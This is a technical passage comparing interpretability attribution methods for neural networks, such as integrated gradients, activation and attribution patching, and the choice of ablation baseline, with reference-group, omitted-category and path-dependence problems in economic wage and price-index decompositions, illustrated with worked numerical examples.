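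The gradient of the output with respect to an input depends only on the function, so integrated gradients satisfies the axiom by giving the same input scores to any two networks that compute the same function. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, among the other methods that satisfy it. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation violate the axiom because they replace gradients with ratios of finite changes and pass these back layer by layer. The chain rule ensures that gradients don't depend on how the network divides the function into layers, but it doesn't hold for these ratios.

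The axiom that networks computing the same function must receive the same attributions can't apply unchanged to circuits. One network might compute x² − y² by squaring both numbers and subtracting, while another multiplies x + y by x − y. Their outputs always agree, but an explanation that gave both the same circuit would be wrong about at least one of them. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) allows for attribution methods that depend on the implementation, and circuit analysis has to be one of these. It seems right to require only that a head's score stay the same when a rewrite leaves the head attending to the same tokens and writing the same output.

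Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, take a similar position. They consider rewrites that apply the same transformation to a layer's activations for every input, and argue that any quantity that changes under such a rewrite is a property of the parameters, not of the function. They accept that the geometry of the trained weights is a fact about the model we actually have, but say that researchers must show it is stable across training runs before claiming anything more general. A circuit paper about a single model can therefore report a weight-dependent measurement that is correct, but that measurement can't establish by itself which heads matter to the model's behaviour.

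### Which circuit scores are exposed

Most of the circuit scores described so far multiply a change in activation by a gradient, and none is a raw weight gradient. As in the previous section, rescaling the coordinates leaves such a product unchanged, but mixing them changes their individual scores. The table shows the effect of rewriting the query-key or value-output pairs.

| Score | After rescaling | After mixing |
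|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient for one weight matrix | Changes | Changes |
| Size of one coordinate of a query, key or value | Changes | Changes |
| Change × gradient for one such coordinate | Same | Changes |
| Change × gradient summed over the whole vector | Same | Same |
| Effect of replacing a head's whole output | Same | Same |
| Edge weight through a frozen head | Same | Same |
| Attribution to the model's inputs | Same | Same |

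With rotary encodings, a rewrite that preserves the network's function can mix query and key coordinates only within their pairs, so the summed score of each pair also stays the same. This restriction doesn't apply to value coordinates, so their pair sums can change.

Kim proves that the product BA sets no upper bound on the effect of deleting a single coordinate, such as coordinate 5. The product is a sum of terms, each formed from one column of B and the matching row of A. If there are at least two terms, mixing the coordinates with a suitable G can make any one term arbitrarily large without changing the sum.

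In Llama-style models, a rewrite that preserves the network's function can make an MLP neuron's activation c times larger and its output weights c times smaller, but it can't mix neurons, because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately. Such a rewrite can change a list of the most active neurons, but not the scores that Arora and colleagues give to neurons. In pruning, the raw gradient length that Kim tested is cruder than some established scores. A common alternative multiplies each head's output by a mask and takes the gradient with respect to the mask. That gradient is the head's output times the output's gradient, so none of these rewrites affects it.

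### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to balance the weights before computing gradients. For a pair B and A, rescale B by

c = √(|A| / |B|)

and A by 1/c, where |A| is the square root of the sum of A's squared entries. Both matrices then have the same size. In the example with weights 2 and 3, both become √6, whichever version we start from. In all 66 of Kim's audits, balancing made the top three heads agree. But it picks one version by convention, does nothing about mixing, and doesn't make the gradient a good guide to which heads to prune.

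*Function-space ablation* uses no gradients. It removes a head's output and measures how much the logits change, which takes one extra run of the model per head. Both versions of the model again had the same top three heads in all 66 audits, as expected, because both undergo the same intervention.

For mixing, Kim proposes a *quotient-space score*, so called because it treats all factorizations of the same product as one object. Let Z be the gradient of the loss with respect to the product BA. The score is

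|Π_B Z + Z Π_A − Π_B Z Π_A|

where Π_B projects onto the column space of B and Π_A onto the row space of A. It measures how steeply the loss changes as the product varies without changing its rank. No choice of G affects it, because Z and both projections stay the same. In the one-weight example the score is 1 before and after rescaling, while the gradient length goes from 3.6 to 20. It has two limitations. It scores the product as a whole and gives nothing to individual coordinates. It also requires the loss to depend on B and A only through BA, which rotary encodings rule out for queries and keys.

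Researchers can also describe a head from the start by the products of its weight matrices. The query-key product W_Q W_Kᵀ determines what the head attends to, and the value-output product determines what it writes. Kamath and colleagues' method of splitting attention scores between pairs of features uses the query-key product, so rescaling doesn't affect it.

Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, shows that such products can be informative even when the model isn't run on any text. With rotary encodings, the query-key product varies with the distance between two tokens. Bento averages the size of this variation, relative to the product at distance zero, over distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, heads with little variation tended to be *induction heads*, which continue a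 repeated sequence by copying what followed last time (rank correlations between −0.55 and −0.74). As Bento acknowledges, the measure doesn't depend only on behaviour, because adding the same amount to all of a token's attention scores can change the measure while leaving the attention pattern the same.

### Cosine similarity

Reparameterization can also change the cosine similarity between two internal vectors, which researchers often use to judge whether the vectors are related. For example, the keys (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.71. If we multiply the first key coordinate by 10 and divide the first query coordinate by 10, the keys become (10, 0) and (10, 1). Their similarity rises to 0.995, but every attention score stays the same. Yao and colleagues show that the problem persists with rotary encodings, since each pair of coordinates can still have its own scale.

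This affects KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarities. It could discard different tokens in two versions of the same model. Yao and colleagues don't dispute that KeyDiff works in practice, but they propose an invariant alternative, the average over actual queries q of the squared difference between q · k₁ and q · k₂. This measures how much attention scores would change if one key replaced the other, which is arguably the relevant quantity for deciding which keys to discard.

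Cain repeated the digit experiment from the previous section on a network that classifies small photographs, again without changing any predictions. The similarities changed by only 0.05 on average, but the overlap between lists of ten nearest neighbours was still 0.72. One remedy is to *whiten* the activations before measuring cosines, which means rescaling them so that they vary equally in all directions. The results then agree between versions of the network, but they depend on the dataset used for the rescaling.

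Cain's result doesn't carry over directly to a transformer's residual stream. Cain could apply any invertible matrix because the next step was a plain linear classifier. In the residual stream, the only function-preserving change that van Nierop identifies is a single rotation shared by all layers, and rotations preserve cosines. Query-key and value-output rewrites leave the stream unchanged. Comparing two residual-stream directions by their cosine is therefore much safer than comparing two keys that way.

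## Why can the split of a wage gap reverse when the reference changes?

So far the reference has stayed fixed, usually at zero, while the units or the weights changed. Changing the reference can also change the scores, and can even turn a positive contribution negative. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s in a setting with simpler arithmetic, the difference in average pay between two groups of workers.

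### Two ways to split a gap of 6

The standard tool is the *Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition*, which Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder published separately in 1973. It splits the gap between two averages into an *explained* part, due to differences in measured characteristics such as schooling, and an *unexplained* part, due to differences in how the groups are paid for the same characteristics. Economists fit a separate line to each group's wages:

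wage = intercept + return × years of schooling

Suppose they find the following.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean years of schooling | 14 | 12 |
| Return per year | 1 | 2 |
| Intercept | 16 | 0 |
| Mean wage | 30 | 24 |

The gap is 6, and the groups differ by two years of schooling. At group A's return, those two years are worth 2, which leaves 4 unexplained. At group B's return they are worth 4, which leaves 2. The group that supplies the return is the *reference group*. With S for mean schooling, β for the return and α for the intercept, the two splits are

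gap = (S_A − S_B)β_A + [S_B(β_A − β_B) + α_A − α_B]

gap = (S_A − S_B)β_B + [S_A(β_A − β_B) + α_A − α_B]

The first term on each line is the explained part and the bracket is the unexplained part. The two explained parts differ by (S_A − S_B)(β_A − β_B), which is 2 × (−1) = −2. This product depends on both differences, so it is zero if the groups have either the same schooling or the same return. Fortin, Lemieux and Firpo (2010), in *Decomposition Methods in Economics*, mention a version that reports the product separately. With group B as the reference, this version splits the gap into 4 for schooling, 4 for pay and −2 for the two together.

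Oaxaca (2009), in *The Econometrics of Wage Decompositions*, calls this the *index number problem*. The name comes from price statistics, where a change in spending can be split into price and quantity changes using either year's prices.

The unexplained part is the vertical distance between the two wage lines, measured at 12 years of schooling if A is the reference group and at 14 years if B is. In the table, A's line is higher at both points. But if A's intercept were 13, the lines would cross at 13 years. Workers in A would earn 1 more than equally schooled workers in B at 12 years, and 1 less at 14 years. The gap would then be 3, and its unexplained part would be +1 with A as the reference group and −1 with B. Anyone who reads the unexplained part as discrimination would conclude that employers discriminate against B in the first case and against A in the second.

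With a single characteristic, changing the reference reverses the sign of the explained part only if the return to that characteristic is positive in one group and negative in the other.

Economic theory can sometimes justify a reference group. *Decomposing Inequalities using Machine Learning and Overcoming Common Support Issues* (Flachaire and Picard, 2025) describes an argument David Neumark made in 1988. If employers underpay women and pay men the competitive wage, men's returns are the right reference. If they overpay men instead, the right reference is women's returns. If they do both, the reference lies between the two, but there are many ways to combine them. Oaxaca lists several, including an equal weighting, a weighting by each group's share of the workforce and a single regression on all workers. In the example, equal weights give a return of 1.5, so schooling explains 3. Fortin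 and colleagues conclude that "there will be no right answer" and that the choice depends on which counterfactual is meaningful.

Sources also differ in which group they call the reference, so a paper needs to report whose returns it used. In a similar example with men and women, IZA World of Labor's *Identifying and measuring economic discrimination* calls men the reference group when it uses women's return to value the difference in schooling.

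### Reversals in hospital data

In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) tested how often the choice of reference group changes the sign of a result. They decomposed the difference in hospital mortality between men and women in intensive care. The explained part was due to differences in measurements at admission, such as heart rate, blood pressure and temperature. They created 139 subsets of the patients and fitted five models to each. One of the models was TabPFN, a transformer with 25 million parameters, pretrained to make predictions from tables of data.

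The table counts the subsets in which the explained or the unexplained part was positive with one reference group and negative with the other.

| Model | Subsets with a sign flip | Significant at 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 27 | 2 |
| Logistic regression | 29 | 2 |
| Neural network | 62 | 17 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 62 | 10 |
| TabPFN | 76 | 19 |

Every model produced flips, and the more flexible models produced more. Most of the flips could be noise, though. The subsets all come from the same cohort, so they aren't 139 independent tests.

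Quintero and colleagues examined one of the significant flips for linear regression in detail. Among patients with moderately high heart rates, between the 50th and 75th percentiles, mortality was 3.5 percentage points higher in men. With women as the reference group, the explained part was 0.021, so differences at admission accounted for 2.1 points of the gap. With men as the reference group, it was −0.007, which suggests that men arrived in slightly better condition. The sign flipped because several measurements predicted higher mortality in women but lower mortality in men.

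This is weaker than a clean reversal. The 0.021 is clearly different from zero (standard error 0.007), but the −0.007 (0.011) and the total gap (0.023) are not. Even so, the split gives a doctor a reason to investigate why men arrive in worse condition only when women are the reference group.

Quintero and colleagues prove that flips can occur even when the averages and regression lines are known exactly, so more data wouldn't necessarily remove the problem. If the returns are drawn at random from a range centred on zero, the explained part flips in half of all cases, because each group's returns are equally likely to give it a positive or a negative sign. In real data, the two groups' returns are usually more alike. For example, a risk factor that raises mortality in men usually raises it in women too. For linear regression, the explained part flipped in only 11 of the 139 subsets. The theoretical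 result shows that flips don't require specially chosen numbers, but it is a poor guide to how often they occur. Quintero and colleagues recommend always reporting the results for both reference groups.

### The omitted category is a change of basis

A second kind of reference enters when a characteristic is a category. Suppose that half of each group has high education and half has low education, with these wages:

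| | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| High education | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| Low education | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Mean | 15 | 11 | 4 |

The groups have the same education, so the whole gap of 4 is unexplained. Economists often want to know how much of it comes from differences in how education is paid. A regression can't include an intercept and a coefficient for every category, because the categories add up to the whole group. It has to leave one category out, and the other coefficients measure differences from that category.

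If low education is the omitted category, the intercepts are 10 and 8, and the premiums for high education are 10 and 6. The intercepts contribute 2 to the gap, and education contributes ½ × (10 − 6) = +2. If high education is the omitted category, the intercepts are 20 and 14 and contribute 6. The coefficients for low education are −10 and −6, so education contributes ½ × (−10 + 6) = −2. The total gap is 4 in both cases, but changing the omitted category switches education from widening the gap to narrowing it.

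This is the same change of basis described earlier for activations. Write each worker as a vector (1, e), where the 1 multiplies the intercept and e is 1 for high education and 0 for low. The average worker in either group is h = (1, ½), and the difference between the groups' coefficients is g = (2, 4). The scores are 1 × 2 = 2 and ½ × 4 = 2. Omitting high education instead replaces e with 1 − e. The average worker is still (1, ½), but g becomes (6, −4), so the scores are 6 and −2.

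As in the activation examples, education's score changes because the other direction in the basis, the intercept's, changes. The intercept's direction goes from (1, 0), a worker with low education, to (1, 1), a worker with high education, while education's direction only changes sign.

*Identification in Detailed Wage Decompositions* (Oaxaca and Ransom, 1999) showed that this problem affects a categorical variable's contribution to the unexplained part of a gap but not to the explained part. The explained part depends on the difference between the two average workers. Both have a 1 in the first coordinate, so the difference has a 0 there, and changing the intercept's direction doesn't affect the explained part.

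In Oaxaca's example of American professors, men earned 26.6 log points more than women (a log point is roughly 1 per cent), and 9 of those points were unexplained. The type of degree contributed −19.3 log points to the unexplained part when the omitted category was professors without an advanced degree, but only −1.1 when it was professors with a PhD. Its contribution to the explained part was 4.2 in both cases.

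The sign can change in real data too. In a decomposition by Fortin and colleagues, pay differences between industries contributed −9.2 or +1.4 log points to the unexplained part of a gender gap, depending on which of four industries they omitted. In the explained part, the total for all industries was 1.7 both times, but manufacturing's share of it was about 1.1 or 0.4. Likewise, the terms for a block of directions in an activation can change while their sum stays the same.

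IZA World of Labor recommends reporting only the total for all the categories of a variable, on the grounds that the choice of omitted category doesn't affect it. That is true for the explained part of the gap but not for the unexplained part, where education's total in the example is +2 or −2 depending on which category is omitted. Fortin and colleagues say in a footnote that the problem doesn't arise for a variable with only two categories, but it arises in the example, where education has only two.

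### Yun's normalisation

In *A Simple Solution to the Identification Problem in Detailed Wage Decompositions*, Yun (2005) proposed averaging the results over every possible choice of omitted category. This requires only one regression, because measuring each category's coefficient from the mean of all the categories' coefficients gives the same result. In the example, the new intercepts are 15 and 11. The coefficients for high and low education are 5 and −5 in group A, and 3 and −3 in group B. The intercepts contribute 4 and education contributes ½ × 2 + ½ × (−2) = 0, halfway between +2 and −2.

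The result no longer depends on the omitted category, but it still depends on how the categories are drawn. Suppose a statistical agency divides low education into two equal categories, each with the same wages as before. Although nobody's pay or schooling has changed, the mean of the three categories is now 13⅓ in group A and 10 in group B, so the intercepts contribute 3⅓ and education contributes ⅔.

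Weighting each category by its share of workers, as other economists had done, would fix this. But Yun (2003) rejected these weights in the working-paper version because they force education's contribution to each group's mean wage to be zero. Fortin and colleagues object to normalising in general, because it can leave the numbers without a simple meaning and because the results depend on the sample, which makes studies hard to compare. They prefer a familiar omitted category, such as high-school graduates, and quote a later paper in which Yun accepted that some arbitrariness is unavoidable. Their objection seems right, since an omitted category at least specifies a comparison that readers can judge.

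### Moving the zero point

Continuous variables have the same problem. In the schooling example with A as the reference group, schooling contributes 12 × (1 − 2) = −12 to the unexplained part and the intercepts contribute 16. If we count only the years of schooling beyond 12, the returns don't change, but group B's mean becomes 0 and the intercepts become 28 and 24. Schooling then contributes 0 and the intercepts contribute 4. Yun points out that averaging can't solve this because there are infinitely many possible zero points, so he leaves the choice to the customs of the field.

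Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, ran the equivalent experiment on a neural network that classifies handwritten digits. They subtracted 1 from every pixel, which shifted the range of values from 0 to 1 to −1 to 0, and adjusted the first layer's biases to cancel the change. The predictions and gradients stayed the same, but the scores from gradient times input changed because the input had changed. The scores from integrated gradients with a reference of zero also changed.

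An image of zeros is entirely black in the original network but entirely white in the shifted one, so the two sets of scores compare the digit with different images. When Kindermans and colleagues used a black image as the reference in both networks, integrated gradients gave the same scores. But they defined black by setting every pixel to the smallest value in the dataset, and this reference also failed when a shift in a chequered pattern moved some pixels more than others. They also designed a shift to make the gradient-times-input scores for one image form a drawing of a cat.

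Kindermans and colleagues conclude that methods whose scores change in this way are unreliable. Arguably, the fault lies in assuming that zero always represents the same state. If the reference shifts with the data, integrated gradients gives the same scores for any constant shift.

An ordinary change of basis leaves the zero vector at zero, so a shift is not a change of basis in the sense used earlier. It becomes one if we add a coordinate to the activation that always equals 1, like the intercept's coordinate in the regression. The economists' problem and the shifted network therefore match exactly.

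Language models with bias terms, such as GPT-2, allow a similar shift. An attention head's weights on the different tokens sum to 1, so a bias in its value vectors adds the same vector to the head's output at every position. An engineer can move this vector into the bias of the whole attention block without changing the model's function. Suppose the effect on the metric is linear and a head contributes 5, of which 3 comes from the bias. Replacing the head's output with zero lowers the metric by 5 before the move and by 2 after it. Replacing the output with its value on another prompt has the same effect in both versions, because the bias vector cancels.

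Switching from plain coordinates to dictionary features can change the reference as well as the basis, even when both sets of scores use a reference of zero. Setting every coordinate of an activation to zero gives the zero vector, but setting every feature of a sparse autoencoder to zero leaves the constant b and the error ε.

### Zero, mean and counterfactual baselines

The choice of baseline can change the sign of a score even when the network is linear. Suppose a unit has an activation of 14 on the actual prompt, 12 on the reference prompt and 15 on average over a dataset, and the metric rises by 1 when the activation rises by 1. The unit's score is 14 with a baseline of zero, 2 with the reference prompt as the baseline and −1 with the dataset average.

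These scores measure different things. With zero as the reference, the score measures what happens when the unit outputs nothing. With the second prompt, it measures what the difference between the two inputs contributes, and with the mean, it measures how unusual this activation is. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a general version of this distinction for a simplified model. Patching a component in from another input has an effect proportional to the difference between its two values, while ablating it has an effect proportional to its own value. Neither effect limits the size of the other without further assumptions.

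Each baseline has a practical drawback:

- **Zero** needs no second prompt, and it is still in use. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) includes integrated gradients with zero head outputs among the methods it compares. But Li and Subramani note that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component, and *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, warns that zero ablation puts a model in states outside its normal range. Zero is easier to defend for a sparse dictionary feature, which is usually inactive.
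- **The mean** moves with the activations if someone shifts them, so it avoids the problem that Kindermans and colleagues found. But it depends on the dataset, and the average of many activations may be a state that the model never reaches.
- **A counterfactual prompt** gives activations that the model really produces. *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that such prompts are easy to write for templated tasks but much harder for natural text or behaviour that takes several steps.

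A fourth option, *optimal ablation*, replaces a component's output with the constant that minimises the model's loss. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), the choice between zero, mean and resampled activations can change which circuit a search finds for the same model and task. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that papers often leave such choices implicit.

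A new baseline also changes the total that the scores add up to, much as comparing group A with a third group would change the wage gap. Changing the economists' reference group, however, leaves the gap at 6 and changes only how it is split.

### Clean run or corrupted run

The exact counterpart of the reference group is the run that supplies the gradient. Researchers call the run on the actual prompt *clean* and the run on the reference prompt *corrupted*. Suppose that the metric is

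m = a · g + c

where a is the unit's activation and other parts of the model determine g and c. In the clean run a = 14, g = 1 and c = 16, so m = 30. In the corrupted run a = 12, g = 2 and c = 0, so m = 24. The gradient with respect to a is g. Attribution patching therefore gives the unit a score of (14 − 12) × 1 = 2 with the clean gradient and (14 − 12) × 2 = 4 with the corrupted one. These are the numbers from the wage example, with activation in place of schooling and the gradient in place of the return. Products like a · g are common in transformers. An attention head, for example, multiplies value vectors by attention weights, and both can differ between two prompts.

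Activation patching has the same two versions, and here the match doesn't require any particular formula. Let r stand for everything in the model that can change apart from a, and let a′ and r′ be the corrupted values. Then

m(a, r) − m(a′, r′) = [m(a, r) − m(a′, r)] + [m(a′, r) − m(a′, r′)]

m(a, r) − m(a′, r′) = [m(a, r′) − m(a′, r′)] + [m(a, r) − m(a, r′)]

The first bracket on each line is the unit's effect. On the first line, the researcher puts the corrupted activation into the clean run, which is called *noising*. On the second, the researcher puts the clean activation into the corrupted run, which is called *denoising*. Quintero and colleagues define the explained part in the same way for any regression model, by changing the characteristics while keeping one group's relationship between characteristics and outcomes fixed.

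The sign of a unit's effect can reverse here too. Suppose the metric is m = a + 3b − 2ab, where units a and b are both 1 in the clean run (m = 2) and both 0 in the corrupted run (m = 0). Noising a raises m from 2 to 3, so a's effect is −1. Denoising a raises m from 0 to 1, so its effect is +1. The signs differ because a increases m when b is 0 and decreases it when b is 1.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that the two directions aren't symmetric. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe noising as a test of whether a component is necessary and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient. In the earlier example, where either of two units could produce the full output, noising one unit has no effect and denoising it restores the full output, so each unit is sufficient but neither is necessary. Circuit researchers therefore often have a clearer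 reason to choose a direction than economists have to choose a reference group.

### Where the match is only an analogy

For gradient scores, the match is exact only if the metric is linear in the unit while the rest of the model stays fixed. Otherwise the clean and corrupted gradients can differ for a second reason, because the effect of the unit itself may level off or accelerate. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analyse the resulting error. If a patch changes an activation by δ, then

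true effect − attribution patching score = ½ δᵀHδ + smaller terms

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to that activation. Across 14 combinations of models and tasks, the average error for the five most important components ranged from 7 to 69 per cent of the range of true effects. In GPT-2, one head that ranked 7th by activation patching ranked only 27th by attribution patching.

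Zhang and Wang estimate the missing term with one extra backward pass. On one task with the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, this reduced the error from 19.8 to 8.4 per cent, and a version with five smaller steps reduced it to 3.5 per cent. Such a correction brings a score closer to the true effect of one patch, but it doesn't determine whether to use noising or denoising. In the example with m = a · g + c, the scores of 2 and 4 differ even though both are already exact.

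The frequencies that Quintero and colleagues found don't apply to circuits either. They depend on how often a hospital measurement predicts opposite outcomes for men and women, not on how often a unit's effect changes sign between two prompts. The greater number of flips for TabPFN isn't evidence about language models, because the study used TabPFN as a regression method and didn't compute attribution scores for its internal activations.

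Workers without a counterpart in the other group loosely resemble activations outside a model's normal range. Flachaire and Picard cite a study of 1.7 million Swiss employees in which 55 per cent of women in the private sector had no comparable man on the ten characteristics that best explained men's wages. An analyst has to extrapolate what those women would earn under men's pay. A patched model can likewise enter a state that no prompt produces, but researchers can measure its output there directly, even if that output reveals little about normal behaviour.

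Unlike economists, who can't pay one group according to the other's wage structure and observe the result, circuit researchers can run a model with any combination of clean and corrupted activations. They can therefore report a unit's effect in both directions, as Quintero and colleagues recommend for wage gaps, though this requires a second set of runs. If the two effects have opposite signs, averaging them would hide the useful finding that the unit's role depends on what the rest of the model is doing.

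## Why does the path of a comparison change the split?

Noising and denoising differ only in the order in which parts of the model change from their corrupted values to their clean ones. Denoising measures a unit's effect when the unit changes before the rest of the model, and noising measures it when the unit changes afterwards. With more units there are many more possible orders, about 4 × 10²⁶ for the 26 attention heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit, and each order can divide the same total effect differently.

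### Switching factors one at a time

A *sequential decomposition* starts with every factor at one group's values, switches the factors to the other group's values one by one, and credits each factor with the resulting change in the outcome. The credits always add up to the total difference between the groups, because each step starts where the previous one ended.

Fairlie (2006), in *An Extension of the Blinder-Oaxaca Decomposition Technique to Logit and Probit Models*, applied this to yes-or-no outcomes. Economists often model these with a logit, an S-shaped curve on which a factor's effect depends on how high the probability already is. For example, if two interchangeable factors each raise the log-odds by 1, starting from a probability of 50 per cent, whichever comes first is credited with 23 points for raising the probability to 73 per cent, and the other with 15 for raising it to 88.

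Fairlie's example was the gap in home computer ownership between white and Black adults in the United States in 2000. In the sample, 72.9 per cent of white adults and 42.6 per cent of Black adults had a home computer. Fairlie paired Black and white respondents by their rank in predicted ownership, replaced one characteristic after another, and averaged the results over 1,000 random subsamples of white respondents. Together, the characteristics explained 15.19 percentage points of the gap. Reversing the order left that total unchanged but reduced the contribution of marital status and children from 2.89 points to 1.75. Education's contribution rose from 3.69 to 4.20 and income's from 7.99 to 8.55. Income was the largest factor in both orders, so the order affected the details more than the main finding.

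Fairlie (2017) returned to the problem in *Addressing Path Dependence and Incorporating Sample Weights in the Nonlinear Blinder-Oaxaca Decomposition*, after nearly a thousand studies had used the technique. Fairlie's remedy is to draw a new random order for each subsample and average the results. In the computer example, every averaged contribution fell between its values in the original and reversed orders. Another option is to measure every factor as if it came first, which is what denoising each unit separately does. This avoids choosing an order, but the contributions may no longer add up to the total change. In the two-factor example, they would sum to 46 points instead of the actual 38.

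Fortin and colleagues describe the same problem in many detailed decompositions of quantiles and other statistics besides the mean. One method they discuss avoids the problem by replacing the statistic with a linear approximation, which may be inaccurate for large changes. Attribution patching avoids it in the same way and has the same limitation.

### Adding controls in sequence

Order can matter even when every model is linear. Economists often estimate a pay gap, add control variables one at a time, and credit each variable with the resulting change in the gap. Gelbach (2016), in *When Do Covariates Matter?*, objects that the amount credited to each variable depends on the order if the added variables are correlated.

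A software guide, py-econometrics' *How much do Covariates Matter?*, includes regressions that illustrate the problem with American wage data.

| Controls | Gap between men and women (log points) |
|---|---|
| None | 47.4 |
| Education | 47.4 |
| Ethnicity | 43.6 |
| Education and ethnicity | 45.0 |

If ethnicity enters first, it explains 3.8 log points and education explains −1.4. If education enters first, it explains 0 and ethnicity explains 2.4. An economist could therefore report either that education doesn't contribute to the gap or that education hides part of it.

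The cause here isn't a curve like the logit. Every added control makes the regression re-estimate all the other coefficients, so each step changes the model as well as the comparison. Gelbach's solution is to estimate the model once with all the controls and credit control k with

δₖ = Γₖ · βₖ

where Γₖ is the average difference between men and women in that control and βₖ is its coefficient in the full model. With six controls, ethnicity gets 2.3 log points by this formula. It got 3.8 when added first and 2.2 when added last. Most of the drop from 3.8 comes from its coefficient, which is 0.227 when ethnicity is the only control and 0.133 in the full model.

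With Gelbach's formula, the credits don't depend on the order in which controls are added, but they still depend on which controls are in the full model. The closest parallel in circuit analysis is that adding or replacing one direction in a dictionary can change the scores of the others. Ablating heads in a trained network doesn't re-estimate any parameters, so any order dependence there comes from interactions inside the network.

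### The Divisia index

Factors can also change together and continuously, as prices and purchases do. In the 1920s François Divisia proposed a way to split the growth of total spending, V, into a price part and a quantity part at every moment:

growth of V = Σ wᵢ · (growth of pᵢ) + Σ wᵢ · (growth of qᵢ)

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the price and quantity of good i, and wᵢ is its current share of spending. Accumulating the price terms over time gives the *Divisia price index*, and accumulating the quantity terms gives the quantity index. Each is a *line integral*, a sum of small changes along a path. Oulton (2022), in *The Divisia approach to measuring output and productivity*, treats these indices as the ideal that practical indices should approximate, partly because the price index times the quantity index always equals the change in spending.

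But the indices depend on the path. For example, a household might buy one unit of bread and one of fruit, each at a price of 1, and then go through four changes.

| Change | Spending | Price index multiplied by | Quantity index multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread's price doubles | 2 → 3 | 3/2 | 1 |
| Fruit purchases rise from 1 to 3 | 3 → 5 | 1 | 5/3 |
| Bread's price returns to 1 | 5 → 4 | 4/5 | 1 |
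| Fruit purchases return to 1 | 4 → 2 | 1 | 1/2 |

Every price and quantity is back where it started, yet the price index has risen by 20 per cent and the quantity index has fallen to 5/6. A second round would take the price index to 1.44. Chained indices, which statistical agencies use to approximate Divisia's index by updating the weights each period, can drift in the same way. Oulton (2007), in *Chain Indices of the Cost of Living and the Path-Dependence Problem*, gives this as the main reason not to chain monthly prices, which often rise and fall because of promotions and seasons.

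In 1973 Charles Hulten worked out when the path doesn't affect the result. Hulten (2009) explains in *Growth Accounting* that there must be a *potential function* of a suitable form whose slopes supply the index's weights. The accumulated changes then equal the function's value at the end minus its value at the start. For the split of economic growth into capital, labour and productivity, the standard conditions are an aggregate production function, competitive prices and constant returns to scale.

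For consumer prices, the spending shares must depend only on prices. The household breaks this rule because, with bread at 2 and fruit at 1, it spends two-thirds of its budget on bread before the second change and two-fifths after. If households choose their purchases to maximise utility, the rule requires every income elasticity to be 1, so that a household with twice the income buys twice as much of everything. Real households don't behave like this. Oulton cites a fall in food's share of British household budgets from 25 to 15 per cent between 1975 and 1999.

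Oulton's correction holds the standard of living at one year's level while prices change, which makes the index independent of the path. But the index then depends on the chosen year, and that choice significantly affected the result when Oulton applied the correction to 70 product groups in Britain from 1974 to 2004.

Comparing only the start and the end doesn't remove the dependence on the path. Balk (2005), in *Divisia price and quantity indices*, finds that every index comparing two periods can be written as a line integral along some particular curve, so choosing a formula amounts to choosing a path.

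### The condition for path independence

The same reasoning applies to any smooth function f of several coordinates. Along a route from the reference to the actual state, the credit to coordinate i is

creditᵢ = ∫ (∂f/∂xᵢ) dxᵢ

which adds up the slope in xᵢ times each small change in xᵢ. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, call rules of this kind path attribution methods. A sequential decomposition follows the edges of a box, changing one coordinate at a time, and integrated gradients follows the straight line. By the chain rule, the credits sum to the total change in f on every route.

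To see when the route matters, compare two routes that differ only in the order of two small steps, δᵢ in coordinate i and δⱼ in coordinate j. If i moves first, its credit uses the slope before j has moved. If i moves second, its credit uses the slope afterwards. The difference between the two credits is approximately

(∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ) · δᵢ · δⱼ

This mixed second derivative measures the *interaction* between i and j, which is how much changing one alters the effect of the other. Two longer routes in the same plane enclose an area made up of such small rectangles, and their credits to i differ by the interaction added up over that area.

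The credit to i is therefore the same on every route exactly when i has no interaction with any other coordinate anywhere the routes can go. In that case f has the form

f = g(xᵢ) + h(all other coordinates)

and the credit to i is g at the end minus g at the start. The function g can be as curved as you like. Curvature in one coordinate doesn't cause path dependence, but interaction does.

In the wage example, the mean wage is α + βS. From group B to group A, schooling S rises from 12 to 14, the return β falls from 2 to 1, and the intercept α rises from 0 to 16.

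| Route | Schooling | Return | Intercept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schooling changes before the return | 4 | −14 | 16 | 6 |
| Return changes before schooling | 2 | −12 | 16 | 6 |
| Straight line | 3 | −13 | 16 | 6 |

The first two routes follow the edges of the box, and their credits for schooling are the explained parts for the two reference groups. The interaction between schooling and the return is 1 everywhere, and the two routes enclose a rectangle of 2 years by 1 unit of return, so the credits differ by 2. The straight line cuts the rectangle in half and gives schooling a credit of 3. The intercept doesn't interact with schooling or the return, so its credit is 16 on every route.

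Schooling gets between 2 and 4 on any path that never backtracks. If the return could rise to 10 before schooling changed and fall to 1 afterward, schooling would get 20. Sun and Sundararajan exclude such paths by requiring each coordinate to move in only one direction.

Even without detours, a factor's credit can vary widely between routes. In one of Sun and Sundararajan's examples, a firm's spending on a foreign good is the amount bought times the price times the exchange rate. The amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86. The amount gets a credit of 1 if it changes first and 18 if it changes last. If we explain the logarithm of spending instead, the factors' contributions add, so the amount gets about 7 per cent of the change on every route. In circuit analysis, the choice between explaining a probability and explaining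 its logarithm can matter for the same reason.

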